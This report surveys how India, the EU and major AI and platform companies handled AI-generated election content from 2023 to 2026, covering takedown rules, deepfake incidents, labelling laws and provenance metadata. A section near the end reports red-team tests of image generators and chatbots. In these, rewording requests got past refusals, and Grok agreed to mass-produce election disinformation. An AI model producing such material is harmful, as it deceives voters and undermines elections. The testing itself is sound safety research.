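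The amendment also cut the deadline for complying with a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three. The new deadline covers all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* lists the deadline beside the labelling duties, but the deadline affects far more posts. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its safe harbour.

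Companies had ten days to prepare. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* advised them to use the time to check whether automated detection was feasible.

### The state elections of 2026

On 15 March 2026, 23 days after the rules took effect, the Election Commission of India announced elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry. By 19 April, officials had acted on more than 11,000 posts, according to the commission's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026).

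This figure includes breaches of the campaign code, threats to public order and false stories about the voting process, so it is not a count of deepfakes. "Acted on" can mean a police case or a published rebuttal as well as a removal. The commission gave no separate figure for AI content and did not report how often platforms met the three-hour deadline. It did report response times for complaints from its public app, stating in the same press note that officials resolved 96 per cent of 323,099 complaints within 100 minutes.

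Outside monitors found parties ignoring the labelling requirement. Fact-checkers at the news site The Quint identified at least 19 AI-generated election videos from January to April in four states. None had a label from the account or the platform, and several came from official party accounts. Nineteen videos can't show how common the problem was. Some may predate the binding rules, but all appeared after the commission's October advisory.

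In Assam, a Netherlands-based human rights foundation classed 432 Facebook and Instagram posts as probably AI-generated and counted 45.4 million views. Thirty-one were deepfakes of Gaurav Gogoi, the opposition's main candidate for chief minister, and some of these came from official party and ministerial accounts. The foundation also listed 119 alleged breaches of the campaign code and said nobody had acted on them. It used its own criteria to identify AI content, so the totals are rough. It found that much of the material had appeared months before the code took effect, when the commission had less power to respond.

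The hardest cases came just before polling. Sarkar and Mittal's *Electoral Integrity in the Age of Deepfakes* describes a video in West Bengal that seemed to show a former minister discussing a 10-billion-rupee deal with the BJP to split the Muslim vote. Parts of the footage seemed authentic and others seemed altered with AI, a mixture that a label can't easily convey. A second video, which spread only hours before the second round of voting, appeared to show a serving minister taking bribes, though it is unclear whether AI was used to make it.

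Both kinds of video can also spread through private WhatsApp groups, where officials can't see them. Sarkar and Mittal point to years of discontent with the state government to explain the election, which the BJP won with 208 of 294 seats. They do not claim that such videos decided the result.

### Three hours to obey an order

Officials defended the shorter deadline by arguing that 36 hours was too slow once a post had gone viral. That is hard to dispute, but three hours leaves platforms very little time to decide whether a post is legal. In a report on the rules, Singh expects platforms to rely more on automated removal, which may delete satire and political comment, and expects small companies to struggle with the cost. In March 2026, MediaNama filed a freedom-of-information request to find out whether MeitY had consulted anyone about the three-hour limit (MediaNama, 2026).

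The more serious objection concerns who orders takedowns. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) distinguishes blocking orders under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which require one of several specified grounds, from notices about unlawful content under Section 79. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) relays the criticism that the simpler procedure, which runs through a government portal, involves no hearing, independent review or public disclosure. Singh (2026) reports in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* that users whose posts are removed this way have little legal recourse.

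On 30 March 2026, during the state campaigns, MeitY proposed a draft under which platforms would have to follow its advisories to keep their safe harbour. A demand like the one it made on 1 March 2024 could then have had legal weight from the day MeitY sent it. The digital rights group SFLC.in objects that the government can issue advisories without parliamentary scrutiny, whereas it must lay rules before Parliament for 30 days. The ministry does not appear to have adopted the draft.

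The concern about censorship became more concrete in October 2026, when protesters demanded the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar. During the protests, MeitY urged platforms to act quickly on misleading posts (Hindustan Times, *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests*, 2026), and SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) describes a crackdown on social media dissent. Some posts may well have been false, but a government that can remove criticism of its chief election official within hours needs more outside checks than these rules provide.

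Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports that in December the ministry asked platforms to show users the takedown notices that affect them, but not blocking orders under Section 69A. This would help people challenge a removal, but the request is only an advisory.

The courts have not settled whether the takedown system is lawful. X lost a first challenge and appealed, and the comedian Kunal Kamra brought another case in Bombay. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court paused the High Court challenges while it considered whether to hear them itself, as the government had requested, according to thetechtrace, in *Edition 34*. Seven more states are due to vote between February and December 2027. Intelligence officials already expect AI-generated videos of leading politicians, according to Nanjappa (2026), in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP,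 Punjab, Manipur*.

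## The European Union: quick guidelines and slow laws

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published election guidelines for large online platforms on 26 March 2024. That was 47 days after it opened a consultation on them and 72 days before voting began in the European Parliament election. The Commission had proposed laws on AI and political advertising in 2021, but their main rules on deepfakes and political ads did not apply until well after that election. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election. The Commission opened a case against TikTok 11 days later and was still asking the company for information in October 2026.

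### The fake recording in Slovakia

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a crudely faked recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. According to the press freedom group IPI, the recording had poor sound but was subtitled, and its only picture was a still image of the two. Both immediately denied that the conversation was real, and fact-checkers agreed.

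*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that the clip spread through social networks and chain emails and that tens of thousands of people heard it. Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court, posted it to his more than 10,000 followers on Telegram. Slovakia bars the media from discussing elections during a silence period before the vote. The rule predates social media, and in 2023 it made the fake harder to rebut.

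Šimečka's party lost to that of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) states as fact that the fake swung the result. People who believed this pointed to exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) offers another explanation for his lead in those polls, that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. The exit polls are poor evidence in any case, because they record how people have just voted. If the fake had turned voters against Šimečka, the polls should have shown that too.

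The margin also makes a decisive effect unlikely. Fico's party finished about 148,000 votes ahead, so closing the gap would have required around 74,000 people to switch from one party to the other. That would be most or all of an audience in the tens of thousands. However, the audience may have been larger, because nobody can count private forwards of the clip, and a fake can also affect who votes. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the clip mobilised disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative for lack of data.

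De Nadal and Jančárik leave open the possibility that the fake had an effect. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation, so the clip may have mostly confirmed existing suspicions. Fico said nothing about it, but other prominent politicians shared it. De Nadal and Jančárik see this as a counterpart to the liar's dividend: a politician spreads a fake while claiming to believe it.

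### Guidelines in 47 days

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. It requires services with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to elections and take reasonable measures against them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking it. These duties began to apply to the first 19 services at the end of August 2023, about a month before the fake Slovak recording appeared, but the Commission had not yet explained what they required platforms to do about such a fake.

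Article 35(3) of the DSA lets the Commission issue such explanations as guidelines without a vote in the European Parliament or an agreement among national governments. The Commission consulted the public from 8 February to 7 March 2024 and received 77 replies (Lacourt, 2024, *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs*). It published the final text 19 days after the consultation closed. That was 180 days after the Slovak recording, and 133 of those days had passed before the consultation opened.

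The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) deal separately with making AI content and with spreading it. A service that lets people generate AI content should:

- make the output detectable, for example with watermarks or hidden data in the file
- test the tool for election risks before releasing it, and release it in stages
- block requests that break its own rules on elections

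Under the guidelines, a platform where people share deepfakes should label them clearly and keep the label on when somebody reposts them. It should also require advertisers to label AI-generated content, and it should stop its recommendation system from amplifying deceptive AI material. The guidelines don't recommend removing every deepfake, so they are closer to a disclosure rule than a ban.

The guidelines also contain many qualifications, and most of the AI measures apply only as far as they are "technically feasible". The Commission wanted election measures to be working one to six months before an electoral period, but a platform that started work on the day they were published had little more than two months before the vote itself.

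The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that ignores them must still meet the DSA's duty to reduce election risks, and may have to convince the Commission that its own methods are equally effective. This gives the guidelines more force than India's advisory of the same month on under-tested AI models, which had no such duty behind it. India withdrew its advisory after two weeks, and the Commission may have avoided doing the same partly because it had consulted companies first.

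On 24 April, 29 days after publishing the guidelines, the Commission held a stress test in which platforms and national regulators worked through invented cases of election manipulation. Voting began 43 days later. The Alan Turing Institute found that AI hardly affected Europe's elections that year, which could mean that the guidelines worked or that the threat was never very large. Compliance was incomplete. AI Forensics, a European research group, found dozens of unlabelled AI-generated images in French parties' campaigns that summer, although many were illustrations rather than deepfakes.

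### How long the laws took

The 47 days do not include the time it took to pass the DSA itself. The table compares the guidelines with the laws, using the day of signature as the adoption date for the laws.

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Applies from | Days from proposal to application | Days before or after the European vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA duties for the largest platforms | 15 December 2020 | 19 October 2022 | 25 August 2023 | 983 | 286 before |
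| DSA election guidelines | 8 February 2024 (consultation) | 26 March 2024 | Not binding | 47 (to publication) | 72 before |
| Political advertising regulation | 25 November 2021 | 13 March 2024 | 10 October 2025 | 1,415 | 491 after |
| AI Act, labelling of deepfakes | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 1,929 | 787 after |

In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and then the Parliament and the national governments have to agree on a text. Companies usually then get time to prepare before the law applies. This preparation time accounted for 576 of the 1,415 days from proposal to application for the political advertising regulation, and 780 of the 1,929 days for the AI Act.

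The AI Act and the political advertising regulation had some influence on the 2024 vote because the Commission drew on them for its guidelines. It advised platforms to follow both laws before they had to, and its description of a deepfake closely matches the AI Act's. Platforms received the AI Act's labelling rule as advice 859 days before it became binding.

### The AI Act's labelling duties

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included a duty to disclose deepfakes, 21 months before ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service. But the Parliament and the member governments didn't sign the Act until 13 June 2024, four days after the European Parliament elections ended, and they allowed about two more years before the labelling duties applied.

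Article 50 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to put machine-readable marks in the systems' output. Deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems, must tell the public when they are showing a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

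The duties apply all year, not just before elections, and they don't ban any political deepfakes. Purely personal use is exempt. Obvious satire still needs a disclosure, but the disclosure must not spoil the work. This avoids the problem Judge Mendez found with California's oversized label.

A rule like this works best on campaigns that put their names on their ads. Whoever made the Slovak recording would have been unlikely to label it. The hidden mark might have helped more, since a platform could have detected it without the maker's cooperation, but only if the maker had used a tool that added one and the mark had survived copying and compression.

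In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the labelling duties were due to apply. It changed those duties only slightly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months, until 2 December, to add machine-readable marks. Providers of newer systems and deployers who publish deepfakes still had to comply from August.

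The four-month delay was short compared with the more than five years before it, but it covered all the popular tools then in use. The machine-readable marks that platforms were supposed to detect therefore remained optional for these tools until 2 December 2026.

The Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems much longer, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include those designed to influence how people vote. According to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

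Guidance on labelling also came late. The law firm Claeys & Engels reports that the EU published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI content on 10 June 2026. The European Commission's official guidelines, which explain what counts as a deepfake, followed on 20 July, 13 days before the duties took effect (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026).

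The Omnibus shows that EU legislation can move faster. It took 231 days from proposal to signature, compared with 1,149 for the AI Act. A narrower amendment is easier to agree on than a new law, but the August deadline must have helped too, because the original dates would have applied without an agreement.

### Why Meta and Google stopped political ads

The political advertising regulation is meant to show people who is trying to influence their vote. Every political ad must carry a label and identify its sponsor, and viewers must be able to find out how much the sponsor paid and whether the ad was aimed at them. The regulation restricts the use of personal data to target ads and bans ads from sponsors outside the EU in the three months before a vote. It does not specifically require a notice that AI made the ad, because the AI Act covers such notices.

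The Commission had wanted the rules in place by the spring of 2023, a year before the European vote. Only a few provisions applied in time, including one that stops companies from turning away a sponsor merely because it is based in another EU country. That provision took effect 58 days before the vote.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU, and Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025. Both had withdrawn by the time the regulation began to apply in October 2025. They objected that the rules were unworkable and legally uncertain, and their complaint about the definition of political advertising has some merit. According to the European Commission's summary, it includes any message designed to influence an election, a referendum or a law at any level of government. A charity's ad about a local smoking ban could count, and a platform would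 have to recognise it as political in any of the EU's 24 official languages.

The companies' departure was legal, but it left far fewer ads for the law to cover. A regulation meant to make online political ads transparent had helped to remove them from two of the largest places where people saw them. Google had similarly stopped accepting political ads in Brazil in May 2024, shortly after the electoral court required a public ad archive.

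A European party can't pay Facebook or YouTube to show voters an AI-generated video of an opponent, as American campaigns did throughout 2026. It can still post the video on its own account and hope supporters share it, without the sponsor and spending details that a paid ad would have carried. Established parties with many followers can reach voters this way more easily than new ones can.

Advertisers can also pay influencers instead of platforms. The regulation covers these paid posts, but no one can enforce it without first finding out about the payment. TikTok had banned political ads years before the EU regulation, but the Romanian election of 2024 showed that such a ban can achieve little.

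### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian independent who had trailed far behind in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. The president then declassified intelligence reports on the campaign, and on 6 December, two days before the runoff, the court annulled the vote.

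The court found that violations of electoral law had distorted voters' choice and denied the candidates an equal chance. It cited the opaque use of digital technologies and AI, as well as campaign money from undeclared sources; Georgescu had reported no campaign spending.

The ruling mentions AI but does not identify any deepfakes. The intelligence reports mostly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers whose posts carried no electoral label. AI may have helped run the accounts or write their comments, and TikTok's recommendation system uses machine learning. But the videos that made Georgescu famous generally showed the real Georgescu expressing his own views, so a label for synthetic media would have changed very little. It is therefore misleading to say the election was annulled because of deepfakes.

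The decision was also contested on other grounds. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone. It pointed out how hard it is to prove that online campaigning broke the law and changed a result.

The DSA was better suited to the case than the AI Act, because it covers fake accounts and recommendation systems whether or not anyone used generative AI. The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024, 23 days after the first round. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that officials first had to analyse documents from the Romanian authorities. The documents alleged that bot networks had amplified disinformation. TikTok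 has since reported that it removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians in 2024.

Romanians voted again in May 2025 and elected Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. By then the proceedings had been open for more than four months without a finding. The Commission was still requesting information from TikTok on 9 October 2026, 661 days after the proceedings began, according to Costache (2026) in *Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024*. Regnier gave no details of the checks under way but said that other European elections could provide further evidence, which suggests that the inquiry has grown beyond Romania.

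The Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok on 6 November 2026, but on a different question. It objected to the app repeatedly recommending similar, potentially harmful videos. According to Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026), this was the first time the Commission had concluded that a social network's recommendation system might break the DSA. The reasoning could help in the Romanian case, which also concerns what TikTok's system promoted.

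Cases under the DSA are slow even without a disputed election. The Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, almost two years after opening proceedings. The Commission can demand urgent interim measures while a case continues, but in the Romanian case it went no further than ordering TikTok to preserve evidence.

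## Platforms and AI developers

Between March 2023 and March 2024, TikTok, Google, Meta, YouTube, OpenAI and Midjourney adopted rules to label or restrict synthetic media in elections. The slowest rule took effect about four months after it was announced. Companies could loosen their rules just as easily, and several did in 2025. In October 2026 the Brennan Center repeated its tests of six image generators and found real improvement at only one company.

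### Rules adopted before the 2024 elections

| Company | Rule | Announced | In force | First visible enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Users must label realistic AI content | 21 March 2023 | 21 April 2023 | No dated case |
| Google | Election advertisers must disclose synthetic content | By 7 September 2023 | Mid-November 2023 | No dated case |
| Meta | Political advertisers must disclose digitally created or altered content | 8 November 2023 | 11 January 2024 | No dated case |
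| YouTube | Users must disclose realistic AI content | 14 November 2023 | 18 March 2024 | No dated case |
| OpenAI | No images of candidates and no chatbots that pose as them | 15 January 2024 | 15 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 |
| Midjourney | No images of Biden or Trump | February 2024, as a possibility | By 13 March 2024 | 13 March 2024 |
| 20 companies | Munich accord on deceptive AI election content | 16 February 2024 | Voluntary | None |

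TikTok's rule also banned fake endorsements by public figures, even if they were labelled. TikTok added a labelling button in September 2023 and began labelling some uploads automatically in May 2024.

Google's *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) required election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that shows real or realistic-looking people or events. Cropping, colour correction and other edits that don't affect an ad's claims were exempt. A spokesperson said the reason was "the growing prevalence of tools that produce synthetic content", according to Search Engine Land. The rule was public by 7 September, when Fortune (2023) published a news-agency report on it, and it took effect about ten weeks later.

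At first, advertisers had to write the notice disclosing synthetic content themselves. Under Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024), they tick a box, and Google adds the notice to some formats, including ads that play within videos. Google still relies on advertisers to tick the box honestly.

Meta announced its own ad rule two months after Google (Klepper, 2023, *Meta updates AI deepfake policy for political ads*). Meta's *Helping people understand when AI or digital methods are used* (2023) says the rule covers photorealistic images and video and realistic audio, whether the advertiser used AI or another method. The rule took effect 64 days after the announcement and four days before the Iowa caucuses, the first contest of the US presidential primaries. Neither company's rule has had much effect in the EU since both stopped selling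 political ads there.

OpenAI first enforced its January 2024 election plan four days after publishing it, when it suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Biden's challenger Dean Phillips. The suspension came two days before the fake Biden robocall. The four-day figure slightly overstates OpenAI's speed, because some of the plan's limits were already in place.

Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told users that he cared little about political speech and didn't want to spend his time policing it. Blocking all images of the two main candidates took less work than judging each one, but it also blocked harmless images and did not protect candidates in smaller races.

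Most of the last column is empty because companies rarely publicise individual decisions. A refused ad or image leaves no public record, unlike a fine or a court order. OpenAI did report that ChatGPT had turned down more than 250,000 requests for images of the main US candidates in the month before the 2024 election. Outsiders can't check that number, and it doesn't show how many of the requests were meant to deceive.

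### The altered video of Joe Biden

Facebook adopted its first policy on manipulated media in January 2020. Under that policy, it removed only videos that were produced or altered with AI and made someone appear to say words they had not said.

In October 2022, Biden voted early in Delaware with his granddaughter and put an "I voted" sticker near her collar, where she had pointed. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a seven-second edit of the footage, looped so that he seemed to touch her chest repeatedly, with a caption calling him a paedophile. Meta left up the video, which was made with ordinary editing and faked an action rather than speech.

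The case went to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta created and funds to review its content decisions. On 5 February 2024 the board ruled that Meta had applied its policy correctly, but called the policy "incoherent". It saw no reason to treat fake speech as worse than fake conduct, or AI as worse than other editing software. The board wanted the policy to cover audio, which is often harder to recognise as fake, and recommended labelling posts that broke no other rule instead of removing them.

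Meta's rule for political ads, in force since January, already covered audio, fakes showing people doing things they had not done, and fakes made without AI, so Meta could hardly call it impractical to cover them in ordinary posts. For three weeks before the board's decision, advertisers had to disclose the kind of editing that ordinary users could post without a label.

Meta had 60 days to respond to the board's recommendations, and it announced a new policy on the last of them, 5 April, seven months before the US election. From May, it would label a wider range of AI-generated pictures, video and audio, with a more prominent label for content that carried a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. From July, it would stop removing videos solely for breaking its narrow 2020 policy, but would still remove those that broke another rule, such as the ban on voter interference.

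Meta soon put the "Made with AI" label on genuine photographs, and photographers complained that they had only made small corrections with editing software. On 1 July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September, it moved the label into a menu if people had only edited the content with AI, which was fairer to photographers but made the label much easier to miss.

The board criticised Meta again in June 2025, this time over how it applied its new policy to the fake recording of Iraqi Kurdish politicians. The policy had been in place for a year by then and covered audio.

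### How provenance labels work and where they fail

Meta had labelled the photographers' pictures because of provenance metadata, which is information stored in a file about where it came from. The most widely used standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. An AI tool or editing program that follows the standard adds a record to each file it produces, stating which tool made or changed the content, and a cryptographic signature that shows whether anyone has tampered with the record. When somebody uploads the file, a platform can read the record and display a label.

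Each step can fail. Some tools, including many open-source models that people run on their own computers, write no record. A screenshot contains none of the original file's metadata, and many apps remove it when they compress a picture. A platform may also ignore the record. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, with its metadata intact. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, in the video's description.

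Even an intact record can mislead. It may show that somebody used an AI tool but not whether they removed a speck of dust or added a person, which was roughly the photographers' problem.

Audio labels came later than picture labels. Meta said in February 2024 that it couldn't yet detect the signals that mark content as AI-generated in audio and video from other companies' tools, and asked users to declare that content themselves. Fakes like the Slovak recording could therefore go unlabeled if the people posting them didn't declare them.

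Google's SynthID watermark hides a pattern in the content itself instead of attaching a record to the file. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that such a watermark can survive a screenshot, while metadata can carry more information. OpenAI began to use both in its images in May 2026 and released a tool that checks pictures for them. According to Indicator, ElevenLabs was also adopting SynthID, but some websites already claimed to remove the watermark.

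A California law that took effect on 2 August 2026 requires AI companies to put provenance data in the images they generate and to offer free detection tools. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center pointed out in an interview that the law doesn't require one company's tool to be able to read another company's marks (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). A voter checking a picture may therefore have to try several tools, and even if none finds a mark, the picture could still be a fake made with software that doesn't add one.

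### What the companies loosened

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the programme closed in April. Since 2016, Meta had paid outside organisations, including PolitiFact, to review viral posts, and it showed posts they rated false to fewer people. Meta replaced the programme with its own version of X's Community Notes, in which a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

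Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Meta also said its enforcement systems made too many mistakes and removed legitimate posts. The fact-checkers, who had lost income from Meta, correctly replied that they had never removed anything, because Meta alone decided what happened to a post after they had rated it. Critics noted that the announcement came 13 days before Trump, who had long accused Meta of censoring conservatives, returned to office.

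Community Notes can add a correction that readers trust more than one from a journalist, but the note may not appear on every post of the same image. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that has often criticised X, tracked an AI-generated picture of Trump at a cookout. X attached a note to one post of the picture but not to two earlier ones, although the company had said notes would appear automatically on matching images. Posts without the note received up to 369,500 views. Meta's change matters for deepfakes because a note on Facebook does not reduce how many people see a post, while a fact-checker's rating did.

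In 2023, the year it announced its rule on AI ads, Meta laid off much of its trust-and-safety team to save money, according to Storyboard18's *Meta updates policies on political ads* (2023). X cut its election integrity team that September, and its owner, Elon Musk, said the team had been undermining election integrity. By 2026, platforms had shifted some election work from professional staff and fact-checkers to automated systems and users, according to an Institute for Strategic Dialogue review reported in EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The institute also found that companies disclosed little about how these systems work. The automated systems may well be faster than the staff they replaced, but outsiders can't confirm this without more disclosure.

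AI developers also relaxed their limits on pictures of public figures. In 2024, Google and OpenAI generally blocked these. In 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show 15 politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports the results:

- Grok, from Musk's company xAI, allowed all 15.
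- Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift.
- ChatGPT allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York.
- OpenAI's video app Sora showed people only if they had agreed to let others use their likeness.

Google's Gemini had been one of the strictest in the tests, but after an update that October it produced realistic pictures of Biden, Trump and Andrew Cuomo.

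OpenAI had changed its policy when it released a new image model earlier that year. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, argued that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Public figures can opt out by filling in a form. OpenAI kept stricter rules for Sora because it considered realistic video and audio more dangerous.

Jang's argument has some force, because a ban on all pictures of politicians also blocks satire and harmless illustrations, and it leaves a private company to decide who counts as a public figure. But the opt-out form puts the work on the people shown. A presidential candidate has staff to fill it in, while a candidate for county office may not know it exists. Some politicians were also using the technology to depict themselves. A 2025 ad from Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York shows an AI-generated Cuomo operating a subway train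 and washing windows high above the street. Columbia Journalism Review argued that politicians who embrace such videos make it easier for companies to justify looser limits. Cuomo's campaign did not mean the ad to deceive voters, but Anika Collier Navaroli, a Columbia journalism professor who used to work in content moderation, said it was normalising something that would be "really bad when used in malicious ways".

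### What tests of the tools found

In early 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator with 40 requests each. Half were for compromising pictures of Biden or Trump, and half were for false evidence of election fraud or voter intimidation. If a plain request didn't work, researchers tried a reworded one. A tool failed a test if either version produced a picture that at least two of three researchers considered realistic and misleading.

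| Tool | Failed, all requests | Failed, voting requests |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator | 38% | 75% |
| DreamStudio | 35% | 40% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 28% | 55% |
| All four | 41% | 59% |

These figures imply that the tools failed on only about 24 per cent of the requests about candidates. ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked all the candidate requests, so their limits on named politicians worked, but they would still generate images of ballots in a dumpster. DreamStudio rarely refused a request, but its failure rate was lower than it would have been with a better image model, because many of its pictures contained obvious errors.

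The Brennan Center's tests, which ran from February to August 2026, covered text as well as pictures. Researchers first wrote to six chatbots while posing as believers in election conspiracies, using claims taken from real social media accounts. All six disputed every false claim, even when the researchers pressed them. Norden told Hendrix that this surprised him, because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

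The details of the answers were less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had a factual error. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an answer from Claude that correctly rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Some of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

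The researchers then tried to produce fake election evidence. Every image, video or audio tool they tested produced some convincing fakes, including a picture of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots declined to help produce such material in bulk, but Grok agreed to, and wrote in one answer that its list of prohibited activities did not include election disinformation.

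Finally, the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most of the chatbots got this wrong, even with pictures they had generated, and some made up events that the pictures supposedly showed. The center tested them again after California's provenance law took effect and got similar results. Ahmed (2026) explains in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots don't look for the digital labels the law requires. This seems easier to fix than most problems in this field, since the labels are often already in the file.

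In October 2026, the center repeated its image requests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements at only one company, OpenAI. ChatGPT had sometimes made realistic fakes in the first round but now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. Two tools had become more permissive:

- Meta AI produced a fake executive order on voting by mail, which it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.
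- Gemini's pictures no longer carried a visible watermark, and they looked more realistic than before. The invisible watermark remained, according to EconoTimes.

The other tools had changed little. OpenAI announced its cartoon policy on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms and about ten weeks after the Brennan Center published its study and contacted the main AI companies. The study may have prompted the change, but OpenAI doesn't mention the study. OpenAI said it wanted to stop people from mistaking an imagined scene for documentary evidence while leaving room for social commentary.

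NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported in late October that OpenAI's new image generator made false pictures of midterm candidates in 80 per cent of NewsGuard's tests. This is consistent with the Brennan Center's finding, because the cartoon policy covers election interference and attempts to discourage voting, not pictures of candidates in general. In 2024, ChatGPT refused to make images of the candidates but made fake ballot evidence in more than half of the tests. By October 2026, it was responding to requests for images of ballot fraud with cartoons and, on NewsGuard's evidence, making most of the fake candidate pictures that testers requested.

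Other tools also produced fakes of politicians and elections. NewsGuard tested Google's Nano Banana Pro with 30 false claims that had spread in late 2025, some of them about elections, and the tool illustrated all 30 on the first attempt. In a separate NewsGuard study reported by SpaceDaily in February 2026, Grok made convincing pictures of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with each of five politicians. Gemini refused to show him with Trump but made some of the other pictures.

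The tests show that the main tools could still produce false election evidence more than two years after their makers had promised to reduce the risk, and that the pictures had become much more realistic. The results can't be compared with the 41 per cent figure from 2024 to establish a trend, because the requests, tools and definitions of failure all differed. The Brennan Center also reported whether each tool made convincing fakes rather than a comparable percentage. The tests didn't measure how many voters saw such pictures or believed them.

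### How far companies kept the Munich pledges

Many of those promises date from 16 February 2024, 26 days after the Biden robocall, when 20 technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference. They agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against deceptive AI content in that year's elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*).

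The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists eight commitments, and 27 companies eventually signed it. The companies promised to develop tools such as watermarks, assess their models for election risks, and try to detect deceptive content on their platforms and deal with it "appropriately". They also promised to cooperate with one another, tell the public what they were doing, work with outside experts and support public education.

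The accord covered deceptive fakes of candidates, election officials and other important people in an election, and false information about when, where or how to vote. A picture of ballots in a dumpster shows no official and gives no voting instructions, so it arguably fell outside the accord. The tools in the 2024 test produced this kind of fake most readily. Midjourney, which had the highest failure rate in that test, did not sign the accord.

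The companies set no deadlines, measurements or penalties. The Brennan Center (2024) welcomed some of the pledges but called them "entirely unenforceable". In May 2024, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to the signatories to ask what they had done. He told reporters it was time to "show us the beef", according to CyberScoop.

The fullest assessment is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It compared the eight commitments with what companies had reported in reply to Warner, on the accord's website that September, and in answer to the center's questions in December. About 85 per cent of the signatories replied to Warner, fewer than half reported on the website, and 12 of the 27 answered the center. When companies reported, they addressed about two thirds of the commitments on average.

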